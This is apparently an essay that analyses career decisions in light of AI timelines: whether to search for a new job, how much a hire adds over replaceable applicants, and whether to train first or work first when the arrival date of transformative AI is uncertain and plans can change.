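Suppose Alice would get an average of one offer per ten years of searching, or 0.1 a year. The new job is worth 50 a year more to her than the old one, and searching costs 50 a year. At a discount rate of 7%, a year of searching is worth 0.1 × 50 / 0.07, or about 71. This is more than the 50 it costs, so she should search. At 14%, it is worth about 36, so she should stay in her old job. These rates correspond to median times to transformative AI of ten and five years, so halving the median reverses her choice.

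Even at 7%, her chance of an offer within a year is less than 10%. The post calls this a rational failure, since she is right to try something that probably won't work. She is right only if the gain is large and lasting. If we don't assume the gain lasts indefinitely, she needs at least 17 working years ahead of her for the search to be worthwhile at 7%.

The discount rate is also easy to get wrong. The post suggests using one divided by the person's horizon, such as her AGI timeline. If Alice used her ten-year median, the rate would be 10% and the two sides would be equal at 50. But with a constant hazard, the correct horizon is the average wait, which is 14.4 years when the median is ten. That lowers the rate to 7% and gives her a clear reason to search.

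In the model, every application has the same chance of success, whatever happened to the others. According to the post, this is optimistic, because an employer who turns Alice down may have a reason that the next one shares. Suppose one person in ten like her would get offers at an average rate of one a year, and the other nine would never get one. The average rate is still 10% a year, but each month without an offer makes it more likely that Alice is one of the nine. After a little under five months without an offer, her expected rate falls below 7%, and at a 7% discount rate she should stop. The length of the search then matters a lot, and Alice's limit of six months is about right.

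### Who else would have taken the job

A person who wants to do good also has to ask what would have happened if she hadn't applied. The post assumes that employers recognise ability perfectly and hire the best applicants. If ability follows an exponential distribution, which has few extreme values, a new hire adds an amount equal to the average ability of all the applicants, however many there are. The typical hire is much better than that average, but she adds only this amount because she displaces someone who is also much better than average.

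With ten applicants for each job, the average hire has 3.3 times the average applicant's ability, so only 30% of her work is additional. With 100 applicants per job, the share falls to 18%. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* also uses 30% as its default, but describes it as a judgment call and doesn't derive it. But if a few applicants are vastly better than everyone else, a successful applicant adds more when there are more applicants, because being hired from a large pool is evidence that she is one of those few.

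For the graduate, this matters only if the number of people competing for each job differs between the two career stages. Suppose 100 people compete for each entry-level job and ten for each job she could do after a PhD. Weighting her output by the additional share then lowers the break-even multiplier from 1.45 to 0.86 with a ten-year median, so she should do the PhD even if it made her slightly less productive. If more people compete for the senior jobs, the weighting raises the multiplier.

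The post concludes that far too many people may try to switch careers when ability varies that widely. By its estimate, one more application costs Alice about $690, while it is in the public interest for people to stop applying once the expected yearly benefit of another applicant falls below $18,000. This comparison is unfair because the first figure covers a single application and the second covers a year of Alice's missed donations. Over the same six months of searching, Alice loses $25,000 and her charities lose $9,000 in donations, so she has more reason to stop than they have to want her to stop.

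There could still be too many applicants if people overestimate how much they would add. This is quite likely while employers don't publish how many people apply and how many get offers. The post recommends that employers publish these figures. Until they do, it advises people to apply for a few roles before leaving their jobs, and to seek a career-change grant from a funder such as Open Philanthropy. If the funder rejects them, it advises them to treat that as evidence about their chances and stay in their jobs.

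### Plans that can change

So far we have mostly assumed that the graduate completes whichever plan she chooses. In practice, she will hear news about AI along the way and can respond to it.

Suppose transformative AI arrives in either four or 20 years, with equal chances, and nothing a worker does afterwards counts. She produces 1 unit a year untrained, 1.2 units a year after two years of training and 2 units a year after four. If she has to stick to one plan, working throughout produces 4 or 20 units, an average of 12. Training for four years and then working produces 0 or 32 units, an average of 16.

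Now suppose she learns the true date after two years and can switch without penalty. If she works first and learns that AI is close, she keeps working and ends with 4 units. If it is far away, she trains for four years and then works for 14, which gives 2 + 28 = 30 units. The average is 17. If she trains first and learns that AI is close, she leaves training and works for two years at 1.2 units a year, for a total of 2.4. If it is far away, she completes her training and produces 32. The average is 17.2.

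Being able to change course adds 5 units to the plan that starts with work and only 1.2 to the plan that starts with training. Starting with work gains more because it stood to miss the larger payoff. At even odds, training first is still better, but its lead shrinks from 4 units to 0.2. She should now start with work only if she puts the chance of early arrival above 56%, compared with 75% when plans are fixed.

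A commenter on *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* similarly suggested comparing policies, such as following one strategy until 2027 and updating if AGI hadn't arrived. But the example makes revision look easy. In his discussion with Todd, Lawsen raised two doubts about this and said he didn't know their net effect. One is that leaving a PhD is easier than getting into one. The other is that people may not learn that timelines are short until AGI arrives, when it is too late to change course. A person who learns that AI is further away than she thought can always act on it. The table tests both doubts in the example.

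| What she can learn and do | Work first | Train first |
|---|---|---|
| No change of plan | 12 | 16 |
| Truth known after two years, free switching | 17 | 17.2 |
| The same, but only half a chance of a training place later | 14.5 | 17.2 |
| News after two years that is right 80% of the time | 16.6 | 16.8, or 16 if she can't return to training |
| No news until year four, when AI arrives or doesn't | 16 | 16.4, or 16 if she can't return to training |

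When training places are hard to get, the person who takes one now has an advantage. If the worker has only an even chance of admission later, she loses half the benefit of flexibility. The graduate already has a place, and the university may let her keep the option open by deferring it for a year or two.

If news comes late, the student loses most of her reason to feel safe. If she hears nothing before year four and can't come back after leaving, she is better off staying, and her average returns to 16. The worker also averages 16, because she still has time to train if year four passes without AI, so the student no longer has the 4-unit lead she had under fixed plans. This agrees with Lawsen's view that late news is a reason to act as if timelines are short.

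If she can interrupt her training, the best plan without early news is to train for two years, work for two, and finish her training only if AI hasn't arrived. This plan gives the 16.4 in the last row. In practice, it might mean a master's degree, then a job, then a PhD.

Leaving a PhD may also be harder than Lawsen suggests. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* argues that a doctorate locks a person in for a long time, since it takes three to seven years depending on the country. The two claims are compatible, because a student can be free to resign and still find it very hard to abandon three years of work on a thesis. Switching also takes time. In the example with free switching, working first would be the better option if the student needed more than four months to find a job after leaving.

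The same post argues that PhD students learn slowly, because a project can take years and a student may not find out whether it worked until long after it ends. She might see her supervisor once a week, and the supervisor might not be an expert on her topic. According to the post, people in companies and non-profits usually get more frequent feedback, though having a great mentor matters more than the type of institution. Slow feedback affects a student's ability to change course as well as her skills, because she can't sensibly decide whether to leave if she doesn't know by year two whether she is any good.

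Another commenter on Kidd's post noticed that his method has the same weakness. Kidd told readers to revisit their plans often, but revisiting a plan achieves little if it produces no new evidence about timelines or the person's abilities. Someone who assumes a single arrival date will see no value in looking for such evidence. In the example, learning the truth after two years gains the worker 5 units over never changing her plan, which is more than her total output if AI came early.

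It is harder to say how long to keep looking. Another commenter, whose median for AI able to kill everyone was 15 years away, considered exploring for the first 37% of that time, or between five and six years. The rule comes from a puzzle in which someone sees a known number of candidates one at a time, can't go back to any of them, and wants the highest chance of picking the best one. The commenter saw that the time left to explore depended on when the exploring had begun. About three years were left if it included an earlier job in software engineering, and less than one if it included a computer science degree. The rule also treats the median as a fixed deadline and doesn't count useful work done while exploring, so the graduate shouldn't use it.

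She can instead set her review dates by when she expects to learn something. In the PhD, she would find out by the end of her first year of real research whether she is suited to it. In the job, she can check after a year or two whether she is still improving quickly. She should decide in advance what result would make her switch, and start looking for the alternative a few months before each review, because in the example four months was enough to change which plan was better.
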